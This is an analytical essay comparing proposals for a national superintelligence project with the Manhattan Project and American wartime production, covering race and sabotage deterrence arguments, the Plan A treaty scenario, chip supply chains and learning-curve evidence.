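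The argument about control depends on how quickly AI improves. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up or step in if AI improved gradually. But a sudden leap also leaves engineers the least time to check that their control methods still work.

Some Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who led the work in Chicago, later said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Physicists did the calculation and ruled the danger out, but nobody has a comparable calculation for the danger from superintelligence.

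Katzke and Futerman then use game theory to argue that the two countries could agree to hold back. They describe a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their printed table of illustrative payoffs seems to have two numbers the wrong way round, since it rewards a state for holding back even when its rival races. With those numbers swapped, the payoffs match a trust dilemma.

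| Payoff to one state | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine (about 11%). This fits their claim that inspectors would not need to be perfect.

However, the result depends heavily on assigning a value of zero to holding back while the rival races. The racers themselves assume that a state in that position ends up at its rival's mercy, which should be far worse than a race it might have won. If that outcome is worth −20, the game is still a trust dilemma, but *p* has to exceed 72%, which requires good inspectors.

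*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman thought inspectors would have a fairly easy job, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. Their argument has become less convincing because the largest sites of 2026 both train models and serve paying customers, so inspectors would have to see what the chips are doing. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledged that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make cheating harder to detect.

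The best reply in defense of a national project is Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and use part of it for safety. Under this plan, racing hard early would let the country slow down later and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues object that he assumes China would let the United States get that far, and would then either accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable harm. He also assumes that an American government would want to use its lead to work on safety.

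The years after 1945 are a fair test of both positions. For four years only the United States had atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union did not attack it, and it did not attack the Soviet bomb programme. So such a monopoly does not have to lead to preventive war, which counts against Katzke and Futerman, although the early arsenal was small and Soviet spies had already narrowed the gap. But the monopoly did not produce a safety regime either, which Aschenbrenner expects a lead in AI to do. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the 1946 Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused.

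An advocate can also escape the trap by giving up the first assumption. Chessen and Martell, for example, expected the main gains from AGI to come from spreading it through the economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might benefit this way without a decisive advantage, and they say that keeping a general lead in technology does not require a race to superintelligence. Their argument therefore applies to a state-led project that aims at dominance, not to most of the buildout. But an advocate who no longer expects dominance also loses much of the reason for wartime urgency.

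### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) concentrates on how a rival would respond to a crash project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

They first assume that no major power would let another gain permanent control over it. They add that a superintelligence project is easy to find and damage because it depends on huge data centres, power plants and computer networks. A rival could start with hacking and, if that failed, threaten the buildings. They conclude that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would lead rivals to sabotage it before it gave the United States dominance.

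*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The hope is that neither side would start a project it knew the other could wreck. The paper denies that it is calling for attacks and says it is describing a form of deterrence that "may soon exist". It opposes the secret project but supports a good part of the buildout, including having the United States make more of its own AI chips.

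The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on the question of when to act. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI research advances gradually from one model to the next, and AI systems already do a good deal of it. Officials in Beijing would have to decide which training run was intolerable. If they waited too long, their threat would be useless, and if they acted too early, they would start a conflict over a model that didn't warrant one.

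Supporters of a national effort can also say that the threat is not credible. Rendall and colleagues, who share the fear of a race, think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives. Past sabotage has mostly caused delays. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, slowed Iran's programme without ending it. A government that expected attacks could build the hardened site that Harris and Harris proposed.

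If these replies are right, sabotage is less likely to succeed, but that does not make the project safe to start. Rendall and colleagues think either country might well risk war if it saw the other's AI systems rapidly improving themselves, and they point to Taiwan as a place where a crisis could escalate. An attacker might also only need to delay the project. If the American lead is a year, a one-year delay eliminates it. Sabotage is therefore more tempting when the race is close, which is when the time Aschenbrenner wants to reserve for safety would already be shortest.

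A single national project would be a better target than the companies are now. AI compute in the United States is spread over dozens of sites and several owners, so wrecking one site would not stop the others.

### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought asked in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) whether the United States and its allies would be better off with one project than with several competing labs.

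They found no clear answer to two of their three questions. A single project would end the race between Western companies, but it might make China race harder. A government could guard one project better than companies guard several, but the single project would also attract more determined thieves, and sooner. They thought the answer to the third question, about power, was fairly clear. Competing labs give the public a choice of AI systems and keep any one lab from getting far ahead. A single project might have no competitor, so the people running it could gain far more power than anyone should have. They tentatively concluded that centralizing would probably be a mistake and that governments could improve security in other ways.

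A supporter could reply that the project can have its own checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes, among other things, separating the team that estimates catastrophic risks from the people who manage them, and preparing responses to stolen model weights and internal power grabs. These precautions are sensible, and Groves had nothing like them. But the people running these checks would work for the same government as the project, so a president who wanted to misuse superintelligence could dismiss those whose job was to object.

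Aschenbrenner's point about the chain of command is a better reply, since without a government project a handful of unelected chief executives would be in charge. Hadshar and Davidson's argument is strongest while several labs are at roughly the same level. If one company pulled far ahead, keeping the government out would no longer preserve competition, and the case for a public project would be stronger.

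### Plan A and growth without a war

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five colleagues published on 9 July 2026, describes Plan A, the most detailed alternative to a race. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* was a forecast.

Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments tell chip makers to sell only to licensed customers. They trace existing chips and move them into data centres the other side can inspect. Then they raise a shared ceiling on AI ability step by step, stopping in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. For several years, AIs at that level work on making superintelligence safe while inspectors and other AIs watch them.

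The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, three times the largest training cluster of 2024. The team calculates that a secret programme with that share would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan does not wait much longer than that.

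Plan A is meant to bring rapid growth as well as safety. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with negotiated limits on AI and robots. That averages 70% a year, about four times the American growth rate at the height of the wartime boom.

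As in *AI 2027*, this growth happens in special economic zones, but here all the parties monitor them. To explain why, Alexander supposes that the American and Chinese economies start level, and that America's grows 150% a year while China's grows 100%. After ten years the American economy would be nine times as large, and China would have every reason to panic. The monitored zones let both countries build quickly while each can see what the other is building.

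Plan A treats fast industrial growth as possible without an enemy, whereas the wartime analogy usually links the two. The wartime government had to create demand for bombers because no private customer wanted thousands of them. But private customers want AI and would want cheap robots, so investors will pay for much of the expansion without a war, as they already do for data centres.

Plan A needs some of the government's wartime powers. Officials would decide who may buy chips, where the chips go and how capable an AI may be. The closest precedent is the War Production Board's allotment of metals. The board wanted to increase weapons output, whereas governments under Plan A would allot chips mainly to keep AI from advancing too quickly. A country could build rapidly without a war footing, but under the plan it would not have a free market in chips.

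The 70% a year in Plan A comes from an economic model in which AIs as good as the best humans do most of the work, so it is not independent evidence that such growth is possible. Japan's economy grew by nearly 10% a year from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, in peacetime, which shows that a country can sustain very fast growth without mobilizing. No growth in the postwar or wartime record comes close to 70%.

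Most precedents for the deal itself come from the Cold War or later. The AI Futures Project describes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side keeps its newest computers where the other can reach them, so that a country that cheats loses them. Alexander cites arms treaties, mainly as warnings. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that the two countries should finish the dangerous work within a decade or two, before their agreement collapses.

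Critics doubt that the agreement would ever start. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. He reports that the team's members give Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and that their own analysis puts the chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48%. Another objection, from a reader of the announcement, is that a deal with China would lead to nationalization, because a government that believed superintelligence was coming and was this dangerous would hardly leave it in private hands. Nationalization would bring back the single project that Hadshar and Davidson feared, now under a treaty.

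Supporters of a national project can argue against Plan A that if a deal is this unlikely, the United States should prepare to win. The AI Futures Project answers that the winner would probably not have much of a lead, and would not slow down alone to use it for safety. In *Plan A*, a post on further research, Larsen (2026) adds that nobody has worked through the rival plans, including *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy*, in comparable depth. This criticism is fair when applied to Aschenbrenner's chapter on the government project, which describes in some detail how the project begins but includes very little about how China responds while the trillion-dollar cluster is being built.

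## How the industrial conditions differ

Most people who argue for or against a national AI project assume, based on what American factories did after 1940, that the United States could build at wartime speed if it decided to. Those factories drew on idle workers, adaptable machines and mostly domestic materials, and the companies building data centres have less of all three. But these companies have far more private money, and AI chips improve much faster than bombers did.

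### Idle workers and idle plant

About eight million Americans, roughly one worker in seven, had no job in 1940. The share is closer to one in ten if people on government relief projects count as employed. The first military orders could therefore raise output without taking workers from other employers.

This slack ran out early. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, considers the economy close to full employment by Pearl Harbor. Factories had by then finished only one in twelve of the war's 300,000 aircraft, according to Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. They built the rest while the armed forces grew from 1.6 million people to more than 12 million. Employers coped because women and older people took jobs, working hours rose, and the government stopped much civilian production. So the surge of 1942 and 1943 came mainly from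 diverting resources from other uses, which a government can also do at full employment if it is willing to order it.

American unemployment stayed between 4% and 5% in 2025, so there is no comparable pool of idle workers. This handicaps the AI buildout less than it would have handicapped aircraft production, because labour is a small part of the buildout's cost. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that local labour and land costs matter little, since most of the capital goes on computing equipment that costs about the same everywhere.

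The United States has idle power stations, but the makers of advanced chips have no similar reserve. The country can generate about 1,340 GW but produces only about 500 GW on average. Much of the difference is wind and solar power that operators cannot call on at will, or plants they keep for the hottest afternoons. A data centre that agreed to use its own generators on those afternoons could draw on some of this spare capacity for the rest of the year.

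### Machine tools and chip plants

A lathe or a milling machine can cut parts for a car engine or an aircraft engine. Carmakers had thousands of these general-purpose tools in 1942, and workers who knew how to set them up. The companies still had to replace many specialized machines, and tools were scarce. Field notes that the government was rationing machine tools before Pearl Harbor, when it rationed almost nothing else.

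Only specialized plants can make leading-edge chips, and those plants cannot make transformers or turbines. Manufacturers can therefore convert production only within the chip industry, for example from phone chips to AI chips. This would not have helped much in 2025 because, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the limits on AI chip output were advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies. If die production had shifted from Apple to Nvidia, Nvidia would have had more dies than anyone could package.

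Memory makers have converted some production without government orders. In December 2025 the American company Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply data centres. People building their own computers lost a supplier, much as car buyers did in 1942, but because data centres were better customers. The AI buildout also involves a former car factory, the General Motors plant at Lordstown, Ohio, which the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought in 2025 to make data-centre equipment. The plant is a large building with a good power supply, but it has none of the tools for making chips.

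### Supplies from abroad

In 1940 the United States produced more than half of the world's oil and mined most of its own coal and iron ore. But *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* describes natural rubber as the one strategic material with effectively no domestic source, and by April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all supplies. Many people had foreseen the danger and knew of three remedies: stockpiles, a desert shrub called guayule, and synthetic rubber. The shortage still reduced productivity and harmed the armed forces. American plants raised synthetic output from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, using domestic raw materials and chemistry that companies already understood.

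AI companies depend on foreign suppliers for several things that are as hard to replace as rubber was in the Second World War. TSMC in Taiwan makes most leading-edge chips and does most of the advanced packaging. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on chips, and it ships only about fifty a year. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory. An American programme to replace all these suppliers would take much longer than the rubber programme did, because the knowledge is harder to copy. ASML and its suppliers needed about two decades to turn extreme-ultraviolet printing into a working product.

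These suppliers are in friendly countries and also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego, and TSMC's biggest customers are American. In peacetime, therefore, foreign supply mostly limits what Washington can command. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and they recommend a coalition that pools energy, capital and supply chains. A war over Taiwan would be far worse than the loss of rubber, because it would stop production of the main product, the chips themselves.

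### Frozen designs and new chips every year or two

Wartime factories gained much of their speed by keeping the product unchanged. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) reports that Boeing's Seattle plant built 6,981 B-17 bombers and that the design was essentially fixed after the first 134. When crews needed different guns or equipment, the Army usually sent finished aircraft to separate modification centres so the assembly line could keep running. Ford struggled at Willow Run partly because the Army kept interrupting production with changes.

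AI chips have much shorter lives. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 and about 127,000 a year later. Their successor, the B200, reached its highest quarterly sales within six months of its launch, and by the following autumn the B300 was outselling it. Power per chip doubled from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,400 for the B300, so a building designed for one generation of chips may not have enough cooling for the next.

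Frequent design changes would have been ruinous for an aircraft plant, but chip makers produce in far larger numbers. Nvidia sold more than four million H100s and H200s in about three years, while American factories built about 18,000 B-24s, more than any other American military aircraft. Chip makers can therefore get a lot of practice with a design before it changes. The new design also lowers the cost of computing. According to Epoch AI's figures, a B200 does about 2.5 times the computing of an H100 for about 1.5 times the price, or roughly 40% less per calculation.

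### Waiting for equipment

Construction is not obviously slower now than it was during the war. DuPont finished the first reactor at Hanford in a little over a year, and Ford took 17 months to go from bare farmland to its first complete bomber. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Getting the equipment and connections for a data centre takes longer.

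| Item | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Large AI data centre, from empty land | Under 2 years |
| Transformer, from order | Over 3 years |
| TSMC's first leading-edge plant in Arizona, from groundbreaking to volume production | 3½ years |
| Grid connection for a new power plant (median, 2023) | 4½ years |
| Largest gas turbines, from order | Up to 6 years |
| Grid connection for a data centre in the slowest places | Up to 7 years |

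The transformer figure of more than 160 weeks comes from an investment memo, Galileo Research's *The Compute Arms Race* (2026), and is best treated as a rough guide. The turbine figure comes from Dubach's review of Aschenbrenner's predictions. TSMC can build a plant in Taiwan in about two years, so part of the delay in Arizona came from the location.

Most of the six-year wait for a turbine is spent waiting for a place in the factory's schedule, and it would shrink if manufacturers expanded. They have been cautious because they expanded for a boom around 2000 and lost heavily when orders collapsed. The Defense Plant Corporation relieved wartime manufacturers of the same fear, and its approach would work better for turbines and transformers than a priority rating, which only reorders the queue.

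The research firm Gartner concluded in 2026 that power availability now limits AI capacity, Tom's Hardware reported. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that how soon a data centre gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or taxes do. They estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is over 5% of its value. Its owner should therefore be willing to pay at least double the normal price of electricity to open a year sooner. This explains why companies buy gas engines and small turbines that no utility would choose.

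### Comparing the growth rates

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, so output doubled every 12 months on average. But growth slowed sharply, from a doubling every 7 months between 1940 and 1941 to one every 14 months between 1942 and 1943. At the pace of 1943 to 1944, another doubling would have taken more than six years.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. By this measure, chip makers are expanding faster than the aircraft industry did on average, and about as fast as it did between 1941 and 1942.

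But this compares the computing power of chips with a count of aircraft. Epoch AI's sales estimates also give the number of chips of each type, their rated power and their approximate price, so the comparison can be made in other units.

| What is counted | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, by number | 1940–1944 | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| US military aircraft, by weight | 1941–1944 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
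| AI chips sold, by computing power | Since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| AI chips sold, by computing power | Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 2.9-fold | 8 months |
| AI chips sold, by rated power | Same | 2.0-fold | 12 months |
| AI chips sold, by cost | Same | 1.8-fold | 15 months |
| AI chips sold, by number | Same | 1.2-fold | Almost 4 years |

In megawatts, the AI chip industry was growing at exactly the average wartime rate for aircraft. The chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 had a rated power of about 1,100 MW, and those sold a year later about 2,100 MW. (Epoch AI gives no power rating for one older Amazon chip, but including it would make little difference.)

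The answers differ because newer chips draw more power and do more computing per watt. Over that year, the number of chips rose 1.2-fold, power per chip 1.7-fold, and computing per watt 1.4-fold. The product of these is the 2.9-fold rise in computing power. Single data centres show the same pattern. Epoch AI finds that the record for power at one site doubles every 10 months and the record for computing every 7 months, which also implies that computing per watt rises about 1.4-fold a year.

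Chip counts understate the growth in the industry's output, because a B200 contains two large dies and an H100 contains one. Aircraft counts understate wartime growth in a similar way. Many of the aircraft built in 1941 were small trainers, while many of those built in 1944 were four-engined bombers. Total airframe weight rose about twelvefold over those three years, while the number of aircraft rose fivefold.

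Weight for aircraft and megawatts for AI chips are probably the fairest units to compare, since both roughly track how much factories and builders have to supply. By these measures, the aircraft industry grew slightly faster than the AI chip industry has, though in a much smaller economy and with government backing. Computing power is a better unit for judging how capable AI models will become, but even it understates the change for some purposes. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

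The physical growth is unlikely to continue at this rate for long. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 2.5 to account for servers, networking and cooling, so the chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 needed more than 5 GW of data-centre power. If that figure doubled every year, the chips sold worldwide in late 2027 would add demand at a rate of about 85 GW a year, roughly equal to the record capacity that American developers planned to add for all customers in 2026.

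Forecasters already expect growth in data centres' electricity demand to slow. Gartner expects the electricity used by AI servers to rise 84% in 2026 and 47% in 2027. The 2026 figure is well above the 60% annual growth in AI energy demand that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* had projected from earlier trends. For the United States, 451 Research forecasts that data centres of all kinds will need 75.8 GW from the grid in 2026, 14 GW more than in 2025, and 134.4 GW in 2030, according to Quartz (2026). After 2026, demand would therefore grow by an average of just under 15 GW a year, barely more than the 14 GW added in 2026.

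If that forecast is right, the megawatts added each year will level off much as aircraft output did in 1944, except where companies generate their own power. Better chips would still increase the computing power added each year, but only by about 40 percent annually, which means doubling roughly every two years.

### Did war demand make factories efficient?

Some advocates hope that a huge government order would also make AI infrastructure cheaper, because manufacturers learn by producing. They usually cite wartime aircraft and ships, which became much cheaper to build as output rose. Engineers call this pattern Wright's law, after Theodore Wright, who found in 1936 that the cost of an aircraft fell by the same percentage each time total production doubled.

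The law is hard to use for policy because making more of something may reduce its cost, but a lower cost also attracts more buyers, which raises production. Total production also normally rises smoothly over the years, so it's hard to separate the effect of practice from that of general technical progress.

Lafond and colleagues used wartime production to separate the effects of experience from those of time. The armed forces ordered what they needed for battle more or less regardless of cost, and their orders rose, levelled off and fell, so experience did not grow steadily over time. For example, monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours needed to build each one continued to fall.

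They assembled three sets of data: monthly hours of labour for aircraft, ships and vehicles, including new figures from Ford's archives; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and the War Department's indices of contract prices. For each set they estimated

Δ log *c* = *α* + *β* Δ log *Z*

where *c* is the cost or labour per unit and *Z* is all the units made so far. The coefficient *β* measures the effect of experience, and *α* measures the monthly change that would have happened without it.

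| Data | Series | Fall per doubling of experience | Fall per month from other causes | Share of total fall from other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit | 152 | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit cost | 523 | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 7 | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

They concluded that experience and other progress contributed about equally. War orders therefore reduced costs, but a simple learning curve overstates their effect. When the basic model leaves out the time trend, the labour data imply a fall of about 20% each time cumulative output doubles, close to Wright's original result.

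The labour result is the most robust of the three, but it may partly reflect new machinery, which lets fewer workers produce the same output without necessarily making it cheaper. The contract-price result is fragile because the effect of experience disappears when each category of goods has its own time trend. Lafond and colleagues also caution that wartime designs were mostly fixed, while many modern products improve through redesign. This seriously limits how well the wartime evidence applies to AI chips. A doubling of experience reduced wartime costs by 4% to 14%, whereas one design change, from the H100 to the B200, made computing about 40% cheaper. A large order would probably reduce costs more for transformers and turbines, whose designs change slowly, than for chips.

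Ilzetzki examined whether higher demand raises productivity when factories are already busy, using monthly Army Air Forces reports from 61 aircraft plants that built 83 models. Officials tended to give orders to the best plants, so he predicted each plant's orders from all other plants' output of the same broad type of aircraft, which depended mostly on military strategy. He found that a 1% rise in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gain over the following year was 60% to 100% larger at plants already working near capacity. Those plants adopted assembly lines, subcontracted work and did more to reduce absences and quitting. This is encouraging for the AI buildout because it suggests that tight capacity can itself lead manufacturers to improve.

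Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, argues that mobilization made American manufacturing as a whole less productive. He measures total factor productivity, or output relative to labour and capital inputs. He adjusted manufacturing output for consumer prices, measured labour by full-time jobs and weekly hours, and added government-owned plants to the private capital stock. Productivity rose 3.05% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell 1.4% a year from 1941 to 1948. He chose 1941 and 1948 as endpoints because both years were largely free of wartime distortions. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), Field also estimates a steeper fall of 5.1% a year from 1941 to 1945.

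He blames sudden changes in what factories made, along with shortages, hoarding and stoppages while plants waited for parts. His argument is compatible with falling costs for each product. If a plant gets steadily better at making B-24s, then stops to retool for B-29s, costs fall during both production runs, but each new product starts with high costs, and productivity across the whole period may decline. The B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24. Neither bomber was sold on an open market, so nobody can say whether a B-29 was worth three B-24s.

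That uncertainty makes the estimates for the war years doubtful, as Field acknowledges. The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is firmer, but it depends a good deal on counting the government's plants, which added 8% to manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32% in 1948. Leaving them out would reduce the annual decline in productivity from 1.4% to about 0.5%. Some of those plants may have been of little use in peacetime, so the smaller figure could be closer to the truth. With either figure, productivity stopped growing after a decade of rapid gains, but some, including the economist Robert Gordon, are not convinced that the war caused this.

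The three studies are reasonably consistent. Wartime demand made individual plants better at making particular products, while the rush to change products wasted effort across the economy. A crash AI programme would risk the same waste if it pulled engineers and equipment away from other industries. But the programme has an advantage over the wartime economy when products change, because buyers can measure how much more computing a new chip does and decide whether it is worth the price. Field also found that the country lost most of its wartime learning when it stopped making bombers and tanks, whereas chip makers will keep what they learn as long as people go on buying chips.

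### Private capital and AI's own help

Many munitions makers waited for public money in 1940, but AI companies have not. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the worldwide AI buildout one of the largest peacetime industrial mobilizations in history. In an August case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in leading companies' compute.

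Private companies also react quickly. They chose gas engines, leased old industrial sites and redesigned cooling systems without waiting for an agency to approve a national plan. They can do less about suppliers that doubt the boom will last. A turbine maker that fears a collapse in orders needs a long contract or a guarantee, though a technology company with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend could offer one, as the government did in 1940.

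AI systems may help with engineering and management. Google's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, found a better way to schedule work across the company's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of its computing power worldwide. That is a large amount of hardware, but small compared with the yearly growth in chip sales. Today's models are much more capable and could speed up chip design, grid studies and permit applications, where much of the delay comes from work done on computers.

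There is some wartime evidence that better management would help too. Lafond and colleagues cite a 1945 study of shipbuilding in which the rate of cost reduction varied more between yards than between types of ship at the same yard. If management caused much of that variation, an AI that brought every builder up to the standard of the best could save a lot of time. It would save less on a chip plant, where the owner must wait for ASML to build the machines, and less still on a transformer queued at a factory with no room to expand.

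## How the purpose, ownership and public consent differ

Money and better management could ease many of the industrial differences between the war and the AI buildout. Several historians and political scientists object to the analogy for reasons that would remain even if chips and turbines were plentiful. They point out that the wartime government had a narrower goal than AI developers have, owned what it built, and did not ask nearby residents for their consent.

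### When another Manhattan Project would be justified

In 2013 Wellerstein objected to treating the bomb project as a general model for applied science. He criticized its secrecy, cost overruns and drifting purpose, and how little its leaders planned for what came afterwards. The secretary of war did not appoint a small committee to consider postwar questions until May 1945, two months before the first test. The committee focused mostly on publicity and on a bill for domestic control that Congress soon rejected. The United States therefore ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy. Some of its policies were based on the false belief that there was a single atomic "secret" and that the country could keep it for a long time.

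A rushed AI project could easily repeat this mistake. But the late start was a choice, and the project's supporters can promise to plan sooner, as Harris and Harris did with their "offramp".

Wellerstein thought people should want another Manhattan Project only in the face of an existential threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* accepts that "a Manhattan Project for X" is usually a cliché, but argues that AI is an exception because it may be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and there is little time. If that is right, AI meets Wellerstein's condition. However, the proposed project would first bring the heads of the leading labs together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols, which is very different from building Oak Ridge. People can therefore agree that the threat is grave and still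 want different projects.

Wellerstein suggested the Human Genome Project as a model for ordinary science. Government laboratories, universities and companies worked on it for years, and it produced tools that other researchers could use. The Genesis Mission has more in common with the genome project than with the effort to build the atomic bomb.

### Five differences, seven years later

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina, a historian and a philosopher of science, gave five reasons to distrust the comparison, some of which have held up better than others.

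They argued first that physicists had done the hard scientific work before 1942, whereas nobody understood the principles behind intelligence, so a crash programme for AI would be a much riskier investment. There is still no theory of intelligence, but developers have made rapid progress by training larger models and measuring what they can do. The lack of a theory is now a bigger problem for safety, because nobody can calculate beforehand what a much larger model will do.

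Their second point was that the bomb's builders had a well-defined technical problem and knew after the first test that they had solved it, while researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. That point has held up well. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that governments would also struggle to tell when a rival had succeeded. Some senior officials in Washington doubted the first Soviet test in 1949 even after British and American weather aircraft had caught radioactive particles from it on paper filters, and no comparable method exists for detecting a superintelligence.

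Third, an unusual number of the world's best physicists worked on one goal because of wartime recruitment and the arrival of refugees from Europe. AI researchers work for competing companies, and Martin and Halina thought many people who call for a Manhattan Project would be aghast at moving these researchers to a remote laboratory under military secrecy. Aschenbrenner predicts roughly such a move, but there is no sign of it so far.

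The fourth difference, money, no longer holds. Martin and Halina put the cost of the Manhattan Project at $30 billion in today's money and thought that only a wealthy state, probably at war, would spend so much on one technical project. Their example was the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993 when its cost had reached $12 billion. Unlike a particle accelerator, however, AI can be sold to subscribers. According to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, investors have promised between $100 billion and $500 billion to OpenAI's data-centre venture, Stargate, alone.

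The last difference was fear of Hitler, which gave the bomb's builders an urgency that Martin and Halina did not see in AI. Many AI researchers are now very frightened, but often of the technology they are building, and that fear is at least as good a reason to stop building it as to build it faster.

Martin and Halina also found one likeness, in that the scientists who built the bomb could not control how officials used it. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group in Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb against Japan and foresaw an arms race, but officials used it anyway. NYU Stern's *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* makes a similar comparison with today's AI researchers.

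Private ownership weakens this similarity, but only for the owners. Franck's group had no say over the bombs because the Army owned them. Anthropic owns Claude and could refuse to let the Pentagon use it for autonomous weapons, although it lost defence work as a result. An employee who disagrees with an AI company's managers has little more formal power than Franck had.

Martin and Halina thought the electrical grid was a better comparison. Private firms built it piece by piece, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Its ownership resembles that of AI much more closely than the Manhattan Project's did. The grid is a poor model for a rapid buildout, because about half of American homes still had no electricity in the mid-1920s, four decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. It is also a precedent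 for public support without a government takeover. In the 1930s, the federal government lent money to bring power to farms that private utilities had ignored.

### Profit, debt and the cost of stopping

The economic historian Adam Tooze makes ownership his main objection. In his newsletter piece *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people choose historical analogies partly because they are consoling. The Manhattan Project ended in victory, and those who invoke it say less about Hiroshima.

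The newsletter follows up his Financial Times column, which the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), or "AI is not the new Manhattan Project". In it he points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilization, and that the danger to all humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. He therefore argues that anyone who fears AI could kill everyone should look at that decade, when two hostile states were both building the weapon, as well as 1942.

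Tooze thinks the real difference is political economy. The government created and funded the Manhattan Project. AI grew out of private work on search engines and advertising. Technology companies at first financed it from their own cash and now increasingly do so through Wall Street. Its leading figures are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential risks and asked for regulation, critics immediately suspected them of protecting a fragile monopoly.

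The contrast is weaker than it sounds, as Tooze partly acknowledges. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on the nuclear arms race from 1940 to 1996. Much of that went to private contractors, who worked hard to keep government officials alarmed. But the contractors could only lobby for new weapons, while AI companies can decide for themselves what to build, as long as investors agree.

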